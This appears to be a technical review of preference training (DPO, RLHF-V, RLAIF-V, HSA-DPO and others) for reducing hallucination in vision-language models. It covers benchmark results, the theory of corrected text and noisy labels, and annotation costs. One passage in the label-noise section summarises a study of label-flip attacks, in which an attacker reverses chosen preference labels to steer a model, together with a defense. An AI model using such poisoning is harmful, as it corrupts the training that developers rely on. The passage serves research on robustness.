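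*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), in which the trained model rewrites its own answers, uses more careful detection. Two object detectors must agree that an object is missing. If they disagree, two Qwen3-VL models check instead, and they must also agree with each other. The same two models check attributes and relations. The pipeline repeats these checks on every rewritten answer and discards answers that keep failing.

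Requiring the two checkers to agree removes mistakes that only one makes, but it helps less with mistakes they share, and two models from the same family probably share quite a few. Still, training on 5,200 pairs lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with object hallucinations from 51.4% to 12.2% and raised its accuracy on AMBER's relation questions from 58.5% to 66.6%. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hallucination fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%, a difference of about four answers.

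### A reward model for each type of error

*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) used claim-level verdicts to train reward models instead of forming pairs. ChatGPT extracted the facts in each part of a sentence and sorted them into object existence, attributes and relations. LLaVA 1.5 then judged whether each fact matched the image. Jing and Du trained one reward model per category and used all three in reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of each part of a sentence. In kitchen answer A, the object model would penalize "next to a toaster" and the relation model would penalize "to the right of the sink". A single low reward for the whole answer would also penalize the correct mention of the white counter.

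The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model hallucinated in 67% of its MMHal-Bench answers without reinforcement learning, 60% with one reward model that scored whole answers, and 36% with three reward models. Leaving out the object reward model raised the rate from 36% to 56%, and leaving out either of the other two raised it to about 45%. The gap between using one reward model and using three is substantial, even though the benchmark has only 96 questions and GPT-4 judged the answers.

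The effect on object hallucination in descriptions was far smaller. The response-level rate was 6.2% with the three reward models and 7.0% without any reinforcement learning. Jing and Du also list 22.0% for the original LLaVA-7B, but its descriptions were more than three times as long, so that figure is a poor baseline for judging the effect of the feedback.

### Scoring whole answers with a stronger model

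*Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of these projects, introduced VLFeedback, a dataset with about 80,000 prompts covering conversation, reasoning, text in images, medical pictures and other subjects. Four models drawn at random from a pool of 12 answered each prompt. The labeler, GPT-4V, had the hardest job in any of these projects. It scored every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. Li and colleagues ranked the answers by the average of the three scores and dropped any pair with equal averages, which left up to six pairs per prompt.

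Like the overall rankings in *MM-RLHF*, this average can put a helpful answer ahead of a more accurate one. An answer scoring 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33 and beats one scoring 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4.0. GPT-4V's faithfulness scores also had nearly the same distribution as its helpfulness scores, and Li and colleagues suspect that one judgment influenced the other. GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models, and it gave its own answers the highest average by a wide margin. That may reflect bias, but GPT-4V was also the strongest model in the pool.

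Li and colleagues trained Silkie on these pairs, starting from Qwen-VL-Chat. Silkie improved on general tests of perception and reasoning, but its MMHal-Bench rating rose only from 2.89 to 3.02. When Yu and colleagues tested both models for *RLAIF-V*, Silkie had a response-level hallucination rate of 27.1% on Object HalBench, compared with 40.4% for Qwen-VL-Chat. On MHumanEval, the rates were 54.1% and 61.0%, a difference of ten answers.

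Yu and colleagues also trained LLaVA 1.5 on equal amounts of VLFeedback data and their own. The VLFeedback pairs brought the hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 37.9%, and their own pairs brought it to 20.6%. GPT-4V, which labeled VLFeedback, was the stronger labeler, so labeler quality can't explain why their pairs worked better. Their method had two other advantages. It asked the labeler about one claim at a time, and it used LLaVA 1.5's own answers, whereas most VLFeedback answers came from other models. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

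### Weighting errors by severity

An invented person usually matters more than a wrong shade of blue, but plain DPO has no way to tell them apart. HSA-DPO adds a severity weight $s$ to the term for the rejected answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - s\,\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

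With $s = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. Xiao and colleagues set $s$ to the average severity of all sentences in the rejected answer, counting correct sentences as 0. If the detector gives the first sentence of kitchen answer A a 3, $s$ is 1.5. With β = 0.5, the slope with respect to the rejected answer's log-probability starts at 0.375 instead of 0.25, so training pushes harder against that answer. The slope also shrinks faster, and once the log-ratios reach +2 and −3, as in the earlier example, it is 0.028, compared with 0.038 for plain DPO.

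Oddly, the averaging gives an answer with one major error and three correct sentences a weight of 0.75, so training pushes against it less than plain DPO would.

The weight added little in practice. Plain DPO on the same pairs brought LLaVA-1.5's Object HalBench rate to 6.7%, and the weighted version brought it to 5.3%, a difference of four descriptions on 300 photographs.

*Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this loss but measures severity differently. In its method, HD-DPO, GPT-4V finds the errors in an answer and corrects them with as few edits as possible. The trained model then classifies each faulty sentence as hallucinated or not. A sentence scores 0.5 if the model detects the error unaided, 1 if it detects it only after being given GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it still misses it. This score is multiplied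 by a second score, which rises with the number of error types in the sentence and is 20% higher if one of them is an invented object. The first sentence of answer A has three error types, including an invented object, so its second score is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. If the model needed the explanation, the final score would be 2.4 × 1 = 2.4.

Xu and colleagues also selected 5,000 of 23,000 images by adding noise to each and keeping those whose descriptions deteriorated most. During training, they gave extra weight to the image regions that the corrected sentences describe. The table shows the results of adding these components one by one for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

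| Version | Object hallucination, response-level | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.3% | 58% |
| Plain DPO, random images | 6.1% | 51% |
| With selected images | 5.6% | 49% |
| With severity weights | 4.5% | 44% |
| With weighted image regions | 4.1% | 41% |

Plain DPO on GPT-4V's corrections achieved 95% of the full method's reduction in invented objects. The full method's refinements made more difference on MMHal-Bench, which covers other kinds of error, but the two methods differed there by only about ten answers.

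Like most of the 2026 experiments, this one mainly trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. Xu and colleagues also trained InternLM-XComposer2, a 2024 model that hallucinated much less before the training. Its response-level object hallucination rate fell from 9.3% to 5.0%, but its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell only from 33% to 30%. A current model may therefore not show the dramatic reductions seen in LLaVA-1.5.

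### Filtering AI-made pairs with more AI

A rewritten answer can keep the original error or introduce a new one. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (November 2026) tested whether other models could filter out preference pairs with these errors. They showed 8,386 published HSA-DPO pairs to Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, and a pair passed if either judge approved it. For the rest, LLaVA-1.5-7B tried to repair the better answer, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the repair was good enough.

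The judges rejected 568 pairs (7%). They rejected 1,254 (15%) when their prompt included two worked examples. This increase suggests that the verdicts depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and no person checked which set of verdicts was more accurate.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, response-level |
|---|---|
| None | 53.0% |
| Plain DPO, unfiltered pairs | 37.7% |
| HSA-DPO, unfiltered pairs | 38.0% |
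| Filtered pairs | 36.0% |
| Filtered pairs, judges given examples | 40.3% |

Training on one filtered set produced five fewer flawed descriptions than plain DPO, and training on the other produced eight more, so the results are not evidence that filtering helped. Filtering had little chance to help because the lenient approval rule left most of the data unchanged. The filtered runs also used a severity margin, but with their settings it could increase the initial slope of the loss by at most 2.5%, too little to explain much of either difference.

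Xiao and colleagues reported that about 8,000 pairs were enough to bring LLaVA-1.5 below GPT-4V's rate of 13.6%. With a similar number of their pairs, unfiltered, and the same severity weight, Alqahtani and colleagues reached only 38.0%. They trained for a single pass through the data, and different training settings may explain the gap. If so, the settings mattered far more than either the filter or the severity weight.

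### Fewer errors or fewer objects

A model can lower its hallucination rate by naming fewer things. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) measured how far this explains the results of four published models trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B, including the one from *RLAIF-V*. On 500 COCO photographs, RLAIF-V training reduced the mention-level hallucination rate from 14.4% to 3.4%, but it also reduced recall, the share of the objects in the image that a description mentions, from 80.5% to 68.4%. The descriptions were no shorter (93 words compared with 90), but they named an average of 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2.

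To separate caution from accuracy, Lee made the original model more cautious without training it. A language model ends its answer by producing a special end token. Lee added a constant to that token's score at every step, which made the model stop earlier, and raised the constant until recall matched the trained model's. The original model's mention-level rate then dropped to about 7.7%. Stopping early reproduced 61% of the improvement, with a 95% interval of 48% to 74%. The remaining 4.3 points of improvement came at equal recall. The split was similar on a second set of 500 photographs. On AMBER, where the trained model's coverage had hardly fallen, stopping early reproduced only 20% of the improvement.

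The length filter in *RLAIF-V* could not have prevented this loss, because it balanced word counts, not object counts. Making the trained model write more didn't restore the missing objects either. Across the three models Lee tested this way, about 95% of the added object mentions repeated objects the description had already named.

Other AI-feedback methods show the same side effect. On AMBER, the share of annotated objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned fell from 51.0% to 47.3% with HSA-DPO and from 50.5% to 40.8% in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, even though that pipeline adds missed details to the preferred answers. Lee recovered most of the lost recall by adding back objects that the original model had named with high confidence. With those objects added back, the RLAIF-V model's share of distinct named objects that were not in the image was still 5.2 points below the original model's. None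 of the four models was trained on human corrections, but *RLHF-V* also lowered its model's score for detailed description, so the problem is probably not specific to AI labelers.

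## What theory predicts about corrected text and mislabeled pairs

A correction adds words to the training data that the model being trained did not generate. Yang, Luo and colleagues argued in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (January 2025) that DPO can hardly learn from such words. If they are right, human corrections like those in *RLHF-V* are at a disadvantage to pairs that the model generates itself, as in *RLAIF-V*. A separate body of theory on wrong labels matters most for AI feedback, because the labeling model can repeat one mistake across thousands of pairs.

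### Words the model would not write

Like the reinforcement learning it replaced, DPO penalizes distance from the reference model, which KL divergence measures:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose the trained model gives an answer some fixed positive probability. As the reference model's probability for that answer approaches zero, the logarithm grows without limit, and no finite reward can offset the penalty. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can never teach an answer that the reference model gives a probability near zero.

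That holds only in the limit. A language model gives every token a positive probability, so the penalty for any real correction is finite. Its size depends on how unlikely the correction was to begin with. Let Δ again be everything inside σ in the DPO loss. The corrected answer becomes more likely than the original once

$$\Delta > \beta\left[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

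In the kitchen example, the reference model assigned log-probabilities of −20 to the original and −24 to the correction. With β = 0.5, Δ must exceed 2 before the model prefers the correction. At that point the slope of the loss has fallen from 0.25 to 0.06, which is still large enough for training to continue. If a person had instead discarded the model's answer and written a new one with a log-probability of −60, Δ would have to exceed 20, where the slope is about one billionth, and training would stall long before that. A smaller β helps because, at β = 0.1, Δ only has to reach 4 for the new answer, and the slope there is 0.0018, compared with 0.05 at the start.

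Yang and colleagues also follow the problem through the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step. For one pair it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

Before training, Δ is 0, so the weight σ(−Δ) is 0.5 no matter how unlikely the correction is. The first steps can then quickly raise the log-probability of a rare word, which shrinks the weight while the word is still rare. For example, if the log-probability of "Two" rises from −12 to −7 and nothing else changes, Δ reaches 2.5 and the weight falls by 85%, even though the model would still write "Two" less than once in a thousand attempts.

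Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeat this argument in *P²-DPO*, but make a mistake. They write that the log-ratio of an unlikely correction goes to infinity because its denominator is close to zero, so the weight vanishes. But the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the numerator is equally small and the log-ratio starts at 0.

Small corrections face a much lower barrier than new answers. The *RLHF-V* corrections left most of each answer in the model's own words. If the model had given "Three" a probability of 60% and "Two" 30%, correcting "Three" to "Two" would use a word the model would often have written anyway. The barrier is higher for correcting a brand name that the model consistently misreads.

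An experiment with a text-only model supports this distinction. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. GPT-4-turbo revised Llama's answer as little as possible in one set, wrote an answer from scratch in another, and picked the better of two Llama answers in a third. The table gives the best change in score, in points, on two versions of a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

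| Preferred answer | Plain DPO | Loss that pushes the preferred answer's probability up |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision | +0.55 and +5.05 | +7.65 and +5.95 |
| New answer by GPT-4-turbo | −5.00 and −3.10 | −1.70 and −4.85 |
| Better of the model's own two | +4.00 and +5.20 | +4.65 and +5.35 |

The same strong model wrote the preferred text in the first two rows, but only the minimal revisions helped. With plain DPO, these revisions did no better than the trained model's own answers, and clearly worse on one version of the test. With the other loss, they did better. The model could evidently learn from the corrected text, but plain DPO made poor use of it. On held-out pairs, training had moved the model toward the revisions, but it still gave its original answers a higher probability, as expected if Δ had not reached the threshold.

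Pairs that differ by only a few words may also be risky, because DPO can make the better answer less likely along with the worse one. Earlier controlled tests had linked this effect to small edits. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that in more general settings the effect was predicted by how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were, not by the size of the edit.

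Rejected answers can also be too unlikely. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), lowering the probability of an answer that the model would hardly ever write shifts probability toward the outputs that are already most likely. Corrections avoid this problem because the rejected text is the model's own.

### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy called OPA-DPO and tested it on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5:

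1. The model answers 4,800 prompts about images, taken from the *RLAIF-V* data.
2. GPT-4V sees the image, the model's answer and a reference answer, and corrects the faulty sentences with minimal changes.
3. The model trains on the corrected and reference answers by ordinary fine-tuning. This raises the probability of the given text directly, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model.
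4. DPO follows, with the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the new reference.

The DPO stage also includes a term that keeps the preferred answers from becoming less likely, and another that compares the same answer when the image is intact and when it is partly masked. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that contain a hallucinated object on Object HalBench, and the percentage that contain any hallucination AMBER detects on its descriptive part.

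| Training | 7B, Object HalBench | 7B, AMBER | 13B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 34.7 | 51.0 | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 28.0 | 23.2 | 31.3 | 21.4 |
| DPO only | 23.0 | 22.6 | 32.7 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 13.0 | 11.6 | 16.3 | 12.8 |

Adding the first step roughly halved the rates that DPO alone reached. The smaller model mentioned about 48% of the annotated objects on AMBER with or without that step, so the extra improvement did not come from naming fewer objects.

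But DPO alone also worked, especially on the 7-billion-parameter model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that effective learning from such corrections is nearly impossible. A measurement on 200 heavily revised answers found that DPO alone hardly made the corrected answers more likely. This suggests that the improvement came largely from making the wrong text less likely, and that the corrections served mostly to mark the errors.

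Fine-tuning reduces hallucination by itself, so a fairer test of the theory is whether it also makes DPO more effective. On AMBER, DPO removed 40% of the hallucinations that remained in the 13-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning, compared with 14% when the model had not been fine-tuned. DPO also removed a larger share after fine-tuning in two of the other three comparisons. The exception was the smaller model on Object HalBench, where DPO removed 54% after fine-tuning and 59% without it. These results moderately support the theory.

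Training settings are a possible alternative explanation. The fine-tuning stage used a learning rate 20 times that of the DPO stage. It also moved the smaller model about seven times as far from its starting point as DPO alone did, measured by KL divergence per token. Yang and colleagues attribute the small movement under DPO to the divergence penalty, but a low learning rate would also produce it.

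GPT-4V made all the corrections, and models also produced the reference answers. The experiment is therefore evidence about corrected text as a form of feedback, but not about whether people make better corrections than models.

In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *RLHF-V*, more cleanly isolated the effect of the preferred answer's source. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs of its own answers, then repeated the run with the preferred answers replaced by reference answers from existing datasets. The response-level hallucination rate was 13.7% with the model's own answers and 24.3% with the outside ones on Object HalBench, and 34% and 48% on MMHal-Bench. However, the outside answers were complete texts, so the result shows the harm from substituting a new answer rather than from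 making a small correction.

On-policy text isn't always better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training text models on their own answers with training them on other models' answers. After one round, Llama-3 improved three times as much with its own answers. Zephyr, a weaker model, improved more than twice as much with other models' answers, but after that first round its own answers became the better source. This fits the order of steps in OPA-DPO, which trains on outside text first and then does preference training on text the model is likely to produce.

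Evidence from stronger vision-language models is limited. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared OPA-DPO with plain DPO on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. OPA-DPO beat plain DPO by 2.3 points on MMBench, a general test, but two other training methods scored nearly as high. The comparison covers caption quality and general ability, not hallucination.

### Errors that both answers share

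Pairs written entirely by the trained model have the opposite weakness. Suppose one answer is "Three cups stand next to a toaster" and the other is "Two cups stand next to a toaster". Training on this pair teaches the model the count, but it does nothing to discourage the model from inventing the toaster, because both answers mention it.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the general rule. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of the preferred and rejected answers, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

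$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Where the two distributions match, the ratio is 1, so the data provide no reason to change anything. The proof concerns whole answers drawn independently, but the same reasoning applies approximately to a single claim.

The most persistent errors are the hardest to remove this way. If a share $p$ of the model's answers mention the toaster, two independent answers disagree about it with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is 50% when $p$ is 0.5, 9.5% when $p$ is 0.95, and 2% when $p$ is 0.99. Even with ten answers, there is still a 90% chance that all of them mention the toaster when $p$ is 0.99. An outside correction always supplies an answer without the toaster.

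In their experiment on LLaVA-1.5, Yu and colleagues used a classifier to check five answers to each prompt and discarded prompts for which all five or none contained a hallucination. Keeping those prompts nearly doubled the data but raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 34% to 65%, well above the 50% measured after an earlier round of training. Some of the increase may have come from pairs of two correct answers, which the filter also removes. A drawback of the filter is that it discards the prompts on which the model always hallucinates.

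Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, reduce the problem by working one sentence at a time. Their method samples several versions of the next sentence, then pairs a version whose objects are all confirmed by two detectors with a version that names an object both detectors reject. It continues the description from the confirmed version, so an early error doesn't carry over into later pairs. They report about a 92% reduction in hallucinations on Object HalBench. The method still depends on the model writing at least one version without the error.

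Neither weakness has proved decisive. When Yang and colleagues retested the *RLAIF-V* version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on 16,000 of its own pairs, it hallucinated objects in 16.0% of descriptions. OPA-DPO, trained on 4,800 corrections, did so in 13.0%. On MMHal-Bench, *RLAIF-V* had the lower hallucination rate, 38% compared with 45%.

### Random label errors

So far, the labeler has always picked the better answer. Now suppose that it reverses a random fraction $e$ of the labels. Let $g$ be the bracketed difference in the gradient above, with the truly better answer first. A correct label contributes $-\beta\sigma(-\Delta)g$ and a reversed one contributes $+\beta\sigma(\Delta)g$. Since σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ) add up to 1, the average is

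$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \mathcal{L}] = -\beta\left[(1-e)\,\sigma(-\Delta) - e\,\sigma(\Delta)\right]g = -\beta\left[\sigma(-\Delta) - e\right]g$$

At the start of training, Δ is 0, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \mathcal{L}] = -\frac{\beta}{2}(1-2e)\,g$$

With 10% of labels reversed, the average step is 0.8 times as large as with perfect labels, and it points in the same direction. Individual steps are more scattered, but averaging over more pairs reduces the scatter.

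Reversed labels limit how large plain DPO can make Δ, and more data cannot remove that limit. The average gradient reaches zero when σ(−Δ) equals $e$, the fraction of reversed labels, so learning stops at Δ = 2.2 with 10% reversed labels and at 1.4 with 20%. With β = 0.5, the kitchen correction needed a Δ of 2 to overtake the original, which it would never reach with 20% reversed labels. With β = 0.1 it would overtake the original, because the Δ it needs is smaller.

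Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this effect by subtracting the expected contribution of the reversed labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss with the label as given and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. On average, the combined loss equals the loss on perfect labels. For a simplified class of models, and assuming that $e$ is known, they prove that training needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs to reach the same quality. That is 1.6 times as many when $e$ is 10% and 25 times when it is 40%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, where the increase is modest.

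In experiments on text models, moderate noise was tolerable, though the amount of harm varied. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a DPO-trained model's win rate against a fixed opponent fell only from 83.0% to 79.6% as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%. The model had won 47.7% before DPO. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used a harder comparison, against an identical model trained on clean labels, and the win rate fell from 45.9% to 34.5% over the same range. A version that gave suspicious labels less weight won 53% to 55% of the time at every noise level.

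*Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) points out that scores for individual segments can also be wrong, and that a loss built on them needs its own correction for noise.

### Errors concentrated on one kind of content

Suppose that a labeler judges everything correctly except counts, on which it guesses. For pairs that differ only in a count, $e$ is 0.5 and the factor 1 − 2e is zero. Half the labels push the model toward "two cups" and half toward "three cups", so the expected signal is zero however many such pairs there are. This scenario is realistic because some recent models count poorly.

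The next table compares three labelers on a dataset where 20% of the pairs differ only in a count. The signal for each kind of pair is 1 − 2e.

| Labeler | Wrong labels overall | Signal on counts | Signal on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 10% of all labels at random | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Guesses on counts | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Is wrong about 75% of counts | 15% | −0.5 | 1 |

The first two labelers are equally accurate, but a model trained by the second learns nothing about counting. The third teaches the model to count wrongly, and with more data the model learns this error more reliably. Guesses can also do harm if they follow a pattern. A labeler that always prefers the larger number may be right half the time, but it would teach the model to inflate its counts.

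The effect of label errors depends on which pairs they fall on. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse to steer the model toward a particular behavior. Reversing one label changes the gradient by $\beta\sigma(\Delta)g + \beta\sigma(-\Delta)g = \beta g$. In the simplified models they analyze, this shift stays the same throughout training, so reversals on related pairs add up in one direction. A labeler who consistently makes the same kind of mistake can produce the same effect without any attacker. Their defense removes or downweights the pairs with the most influence.

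The robust loss does not help when a labeler guesses on counts. With $e$ set to the overall error rate of 10%, it rescales the gradient for every pair, but a signal of zero remains zero. Setting $e$ to 0.5 for the count pairs would mean dividing by zero. Methods that look for suspicious labels would probably struggle too, because guessed labels contain no reliable majority to compare against. Labels from someone who can count would fix this, but more labels from the same labeler would not. Overall accuracy does not show whether these new labels are needed, because it is 90% for both of the first two labelers. They can only be distinguished by checking the labels separately for each type of error.

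## Records of annotation time, money and computing

Human labels can fix the systematic errors of an AI labeler, but they cost more. In the estimate below, a human correction costs about 27 times as much as AI feedback on one prompt, but reducing hallucination in one more model costs only about twice as much with human corrections as with AI feedback. Few projects publish their full costs, so the estimate combines reported quantities with assumptions about pay, working time and the price of computing.

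### Time and pay for human labels

Rankings were the cheapest human labels in these experiments. Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 rankings, or $0.30 each, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

For *ViGoR* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024), 15 professional annotators judged 15,440 image descriptions written by LLaVA in about three weeks. For each faulty sentence, they chose the type of error from a list. They also judged how creative each sentence was, how detailed the whole description was and what it had left out. If each annotator worked 40 hours a week, the work took 1,800 hours (15 × 3 × 40), or about 7 minutes per description.

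Those images were fairly easy to annotate. Yan and colleagues first tried ADE20K, a collection of complex scenes, but found that annotating it took too much concentration, so they switched to the simpler COCO photographs. Crowded film stills or dense charts would probably take more than seven minutes.

In *MM-RLHF*, annotators spent an average of more than 8 minutes on each question that called for a long answer about an image. They scored and ranked the answers and wrote reasons for the scores and rankings. The dataset has about 120,000 pairs of answers from 30,000 questions, or about four pairs per question, so at 8 minutes per question each pair took about two minutes.

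The project's staffing suggests a higher figure. Zhang and colleagues employed over 50 annotators for two months. If 50 people worked full-time, at 173 hours a month, they would have spent 17,300 hours, or 35 minutes per question. Even at 8 minutes for every question, the total would have been only 4,000 hours. Many annotators may have worked part-time, and some of the remaining hours probably went to reviews and repeated work. A budget based only on the 8-minute figure could therefore be too low by a factor of up to four.

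*RLAIF-V* provides the most useful figure for hourly pay, although it is for a test set and not the training labels. Yu and colleagues paid people with excellent English about $10 an hour to correct and extend long image descriptions drafted by GPT-4V and GPT-4. The next table applies this rate to the other projects.

| Study | What one label covers | Minutes | Cost at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
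| Sun and colleagues | A choice between two answers | 1.8, inferred from the price | $0.30 |
| Yan and colleagues | The errors in one description | 7.0 | $1.17 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scores and a ranking for one long-answer question | More than 8 | More than $1.33 |

Gunjal and colleagues do not report hours or pay for their 16,000 marked descriptions, and *RLHF-V* does not report them for its corrections. The estimate below assumes seven minutes per correction, as in *ViGoR*. The corrected answers in *RLHF-V* were short, which would save time, but the annotators had to write corrections as well as find the errors.

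### Computing and fees for AI feedback

For the 7-billion-parameter model in *RLAIF-V*, collecting the training data took 48 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs (processors widely used for AI). The four rounds used 16,000 prompts in all:

$$\frac{48 \times 8 \times 60}{16{,}000} = 1.44 \text{ GPU-minutes per prompt}$$

This time includes both writing and judging the answers. Collecting data with the 12-billion-parameter model took 50 hours, or 1.5 GPU-minutes per prompt. Training took 6 hours for the other model and 8 hours for this one, so collecting the data used most of the computing. With human corrections, computing was a minor expense, because training the *RLHF-V* model took less than one hour on eight A100s.

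Judging every claim in several answers takes 1.44 GPU-minutes, which cost 4.8 cents at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. These judgments yield up to two preference pairs.

The provider of a proprietary labeler charges by the token instead, so the cost depends heavily on how much the model judges in each call. For illustration, suppose each prompt has ten answers with eight claims each, the image and instructions take about 1,500 tokens, and the provider charges hypothetical prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

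| What one call judges | Calls per prompt | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per prompt | Cost of 16,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | 80 | 120,000 | 400 | $0.244 | $3,904 |
| All claims in one answer | 10 | 16,000 | 400 | $0.036 | $576 |
| All ten answers together | 1 | 3,000 | 500 | $0.011 | $176 |

Checking claims one at a time costs 22 times as much as scoring all the answers together, because the labeler has to read the image 80 times. Discounts for repeated input would narrow the gap. However, scoring whole answers barely reduced hallucination when Yu and colleagues tried it with an open labeler.

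Another way to limit fees is to use the proprietary model only to train a cheaper labeler, as HSA-DPO did. According to Yu and colleagues, the proprietary model had to check only about 6,000 image descriptions for that project. Additional labels then require computing time but no fees.

### Costs beyond the labels

Hourly wages don't include the work of organizing and checking the annotation. *MM-RLHF* needed eight researchers to supervise the annotators, review samples and send poor work back, and a website built for entering scores. Gunjal and colleagues required annotators to pass a training course before starting. In *RLHF-V*, four authors oversaw the annotation of only about 1,400 answers. The descriptions that cost $10 an hour in *RLAIF-V* went through at least three rounds of changes, and at least two graduate students checked each one.

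AI feedback also takes computing and human time that are easy to overlook. For *RLAIF-V*, preparing the small language model that split answers into claims took 1.7 hours on eight GPUs, or 13.6 GPU-hours. That is little computing, but someone also has to write the labeler's prompts and compare its labels with human judgments. Skipping this comparison is risky because a small change to the prompt can alter many labels, as Alqahtani and colleagues found.

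The terms of use for a proprietary labeling model may restrict using its output to train a competing model, so a developer may need legal advice or a separate agreement. The provider can also withdraw the model, and then nobody can use it to extend the dataset.

### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has $10,000 to reduce hallucination in as many models as possible, following either the *RLHF-V* recipe with 1,400 human corrections or the *RLAIF-V* recipe with 16,000 AI-labeled prompts. The budget rests on these assumptions:

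- Annotators earn $10 an hour and need seven minutes per correction.
- A second person checks each correction in half that time, and 10% of the corrections have to be redone.
- Five annotators each spend eight paid hours in training.
- A researcher earning $50 an hour spends 40 hours on either the guidelines or the labeler's prompts.
- For each model, a person validates 300 of the AI-made pairs, at seven minutes each.
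- A GPU-hour costs $2, and each new model needs new labels.

| Expense | Human corrections | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines or prompts, once | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Annotator training or claim splitter, once | $400 | $27 |
| Labels, per model | $1,633 | $768 |
| Checks, per model | $980 | $350 |
| Model training, per model | $16 | $96 |
| **Total for the first model** | **$5,029** | **$3,241** |
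| **Total for each further model** | **$2,629** | **$1,214** |

**Cost per label.** With checks included, a human correction costs ($1,633 + $980) / 1,400 = $1.87. AI feedback on one prompt costs ($768 + $350) / 16,000 = $0.07, so a human correction costs about 27 times as much. This measure is the most favorable to AI feedback, but it treats a correction and a set of model verdicts as equally useful.

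A label's price is a poor guide to its usefulness in training. Sun and colleagues' rankings cost $0.30 each, but training on them left the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench essentially unchanged. One comparison in *RLHF-V* suggested that 200 corrections can replace 2,200 rankings. If so, corrections would be the cheaper option at any price below $3.30 each, compared with rankings at $0.30.

In *ViGoR*, Yan and colleagues trained one version of LLaVA on human judgments and another on feedback from an object detector, which checked whether the things named in a description were in the image. The detector needed no new human labels. GPT-4V then ranked descriptions from the original LLaVA, these two versions and a third trained with both sources. The version trained with both had the best average rank, 1.97, followed by the detector-trained version at 2.24 and the human-trained version at 2.55.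 An AI judge's ranking is weak evidence of accuracy, but this one gives no sign that the 1,800 hours of human work were more useful than the detector's nearly free checks.

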